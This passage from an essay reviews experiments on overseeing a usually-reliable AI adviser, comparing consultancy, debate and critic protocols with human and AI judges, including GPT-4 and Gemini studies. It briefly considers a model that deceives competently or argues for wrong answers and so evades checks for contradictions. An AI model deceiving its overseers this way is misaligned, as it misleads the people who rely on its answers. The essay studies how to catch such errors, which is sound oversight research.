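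The transcripts fit this account. In 399 attempts at general knowledge questions, people who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. They did not find it on the QuALITY stories, where people had five minutes with a text too long to read in that time and could rarely have known the answer already.

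Longer conversations did not necessarily cause the errors, since people ask more about questions they find hard. But the pattern gives no sign that cross-examination made the pairs successful. The simple strategy also helps less as models improve, because a person knows fewer things that the model doesn't.

### Opposing arguments about a trusted adviser

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on two-answer questions they were unlikely to know anything about, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The extended version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

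In the smaller experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their final probabilities. A random half first read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer, so they had a debate without rebuttals as well as a conversation with a single adviser. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

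People were right 55% of the time before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had not seen the opposing arguments were right 69% of the time and those who had were right 73% of the time, a difference that was not significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who had not seen the arguments did significantly worse than they would have by accepting all its answers.

The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in total, and people answered 72 of these correctly (37.5%). Their overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. At New York University, judges were right in 60% of sessions with dishonest human consultants. The experiments differ in almost everything else, but this gap is what one would expect if people who trust an adviser are easier to mislead.

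Even the 72 successes overstate how often people caught the model's mistakes. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In another 12, the person seemed to have learned nothing useful, clicked the wrong answer by accident, already known the answer or broken the rules. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or holds a consistent false belief.

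When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it is the most direct evidence that hearing the other side protects people from a usually reliable adviser's mistakes.

The arguments also made people trust the model less overall. An average participant who started at 50% would have ended up 83% sure of the model's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them. Some of this caution was misplaced, since the model was right three times in four. The group without the arguments had the better Brier score, by about an eighth (p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the group's greater confidence in an adviser that was mostly right.

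However, a Brier score averages over all questions, and the model was right on three quarters of them. A protocol can improve the average by making people more confident in everything the model says, including its mistakes. The group with the worse average score may well have made fewer confident errors, but the paper does not report errors by confidence level.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

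For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave a starting probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. They could not use other AI systems. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. A random half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

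| | Number of people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 106 (with the next row) | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its checklist and online research | – | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |
| Accepting every answer from GPT-4 | – | 75% |

Twenty minutes of research per question therefore left people no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. The ten people who worked without AI were not randomly assigned, and their accuracy varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

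In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer, on average, after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

Research should, on average, make a person who weighs evidence correctly less confident in a false answer, although it may make them more confident in particular cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute the opposite result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of GPT-4's explanation, even a part unrelated to the mistake. However, GPT-4's answer was wrong on only 12 questions, and every participant saw the same 12. If the online material was misleading for several of them, even careful people would have become more confident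 in the wrong answers.

The participants' own explanations support the idea of bias. Recchia and colleagues quote people who became more confident in a wrong answer because they found nothing that contradicted it. One felt they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", because AI is more often right than not. But these were lay people who spent 20 minutes researching surgery or the law of evidence, so they would often have found nothing even when the answer was wrong. A skilled opponent's failure to find a contradiction would have been much stronger evidence that the answer was right.

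GPT-4's checklist was a poor substitute for an opponent. Experts reviewed it for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the checklist were slightly but significantly less accurate than those without it (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second group of 39 people, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but the group was so small that the bonus may not be the reason.

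The main experiment did not include a debate, and Recchia and colleagues stress that a stronger protocol might have done better. They also say they know of no published test in which such a protocol beat open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a leading AI model. Their own consultants were a weaker version of Roger's, because nobody had trained them to be convincing.

### AI judges and a consultant with a free choice

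Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate by reusing sessions they had already run, with AI models as the judges. They kept the ordinary consultancies in which the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, happened to defend the answer it would have given if asked directly. In the debates, they marked the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. Gemini's preferred answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

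The judges sided with the model's preferred answer at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. They were somewhat more accurate in consultancy when that answer was right, but much more accurate in debate when it was wrong. Overall, judges were more accurate in open consultancy on questions with a hidden text, the kind on which human judges have done better with debate than with ordinary consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, and weaker judges did better in consultancy.

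When a model is usually right, overall accuracy can hide the benefit of adding an opponent. A model that is right 88% of the time gives more than seven right answers for every wrong one. If debate makes judges 5 points less accurate when the model is right, it has to make them about 37 points more accurate when the model is wrong to keep overall accuracy the same. With a model that is right half the time, 5 points would be enough. Overall accuracy also treats rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad, though they may do very different amounts of harm. In training, for instance, a judge who accepts wrong answers rewards the model for giving them.

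Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate when an open consultant chose the wrong answer than when a consultant was assigned it. They suggest that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas a coin toss assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. If the same holds for human judges, the 60% in the base-rate calculation is too optimistic for a consultant that argues for a wrong answer only when it believes that answer.

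These were ordinary sessions that the researchers sorted afterwards, so the judges had no reason to think that the adviser was usually right. The results therefore don't reflect the trust that Recchia and colleagues found in people, which would probably lead judges to accept even more of a lone consultant's mistakes. A human judge in a debate might also trust the protagonist if they knew which side it was arguing.

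### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal went further and let both debaters choose their position. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided. Consultancy had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, on which the strong models were right 60% to 74% of the time when working alone.

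The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones. A judge who always trusts a usually reliable proposer therefore scores poorly. On this measure, debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although a simpler prompt for the judge halved the gain for one of those three. For the other two pairs, debate made no significant difference.

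When debate helped, it mainly reduced over-trust. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. The proposers were wrong on 26% to 40% of problems, so this drop would prevent roughly two to four false acceptances per 100 solutions. If the proposer were wrong on only 5% of problems, the same drop would prevent one per 200 to 300 solutions.

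Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed few verdicts and did not improve the score. A second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems either, because it only added arguments in favour of a solution. A critic who is free to agree or object gives the judge information even by agreeing, which an opponent who must always object can't do.

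Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of the two pairs that gained nothing. They found signs of independent checking in 67% to 82% of the verdicts from consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debate. In debate, the judges summarised the critic's claims without testing them.

People could easily do the same. A lay person can sometimes check a critic's objection, for instance by running a program on an input that supposedly breaks it. The freelancers assessing claims about surgery could have done little more than decide whom to believe. The results with AI judges suggest that a critic would help people most when they can check what it points to. Those results give less reason to expect a benefit when people have to take the critic's word for it.

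Measuring how often people are confidently wrong when the adviser is usually right would require a large experiment. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, researchers need about 1,000 sessions under each protocol to observe 100 in which it is wrong. They would need only about 200 if a coin toss decided whether the adviser argued for the right or wrong answer. Only some of those 100 sessions would end in a confident error, so even an experiment of that size could miss a moderate difference in error rates between a lone adviser and an adviser with a critic.
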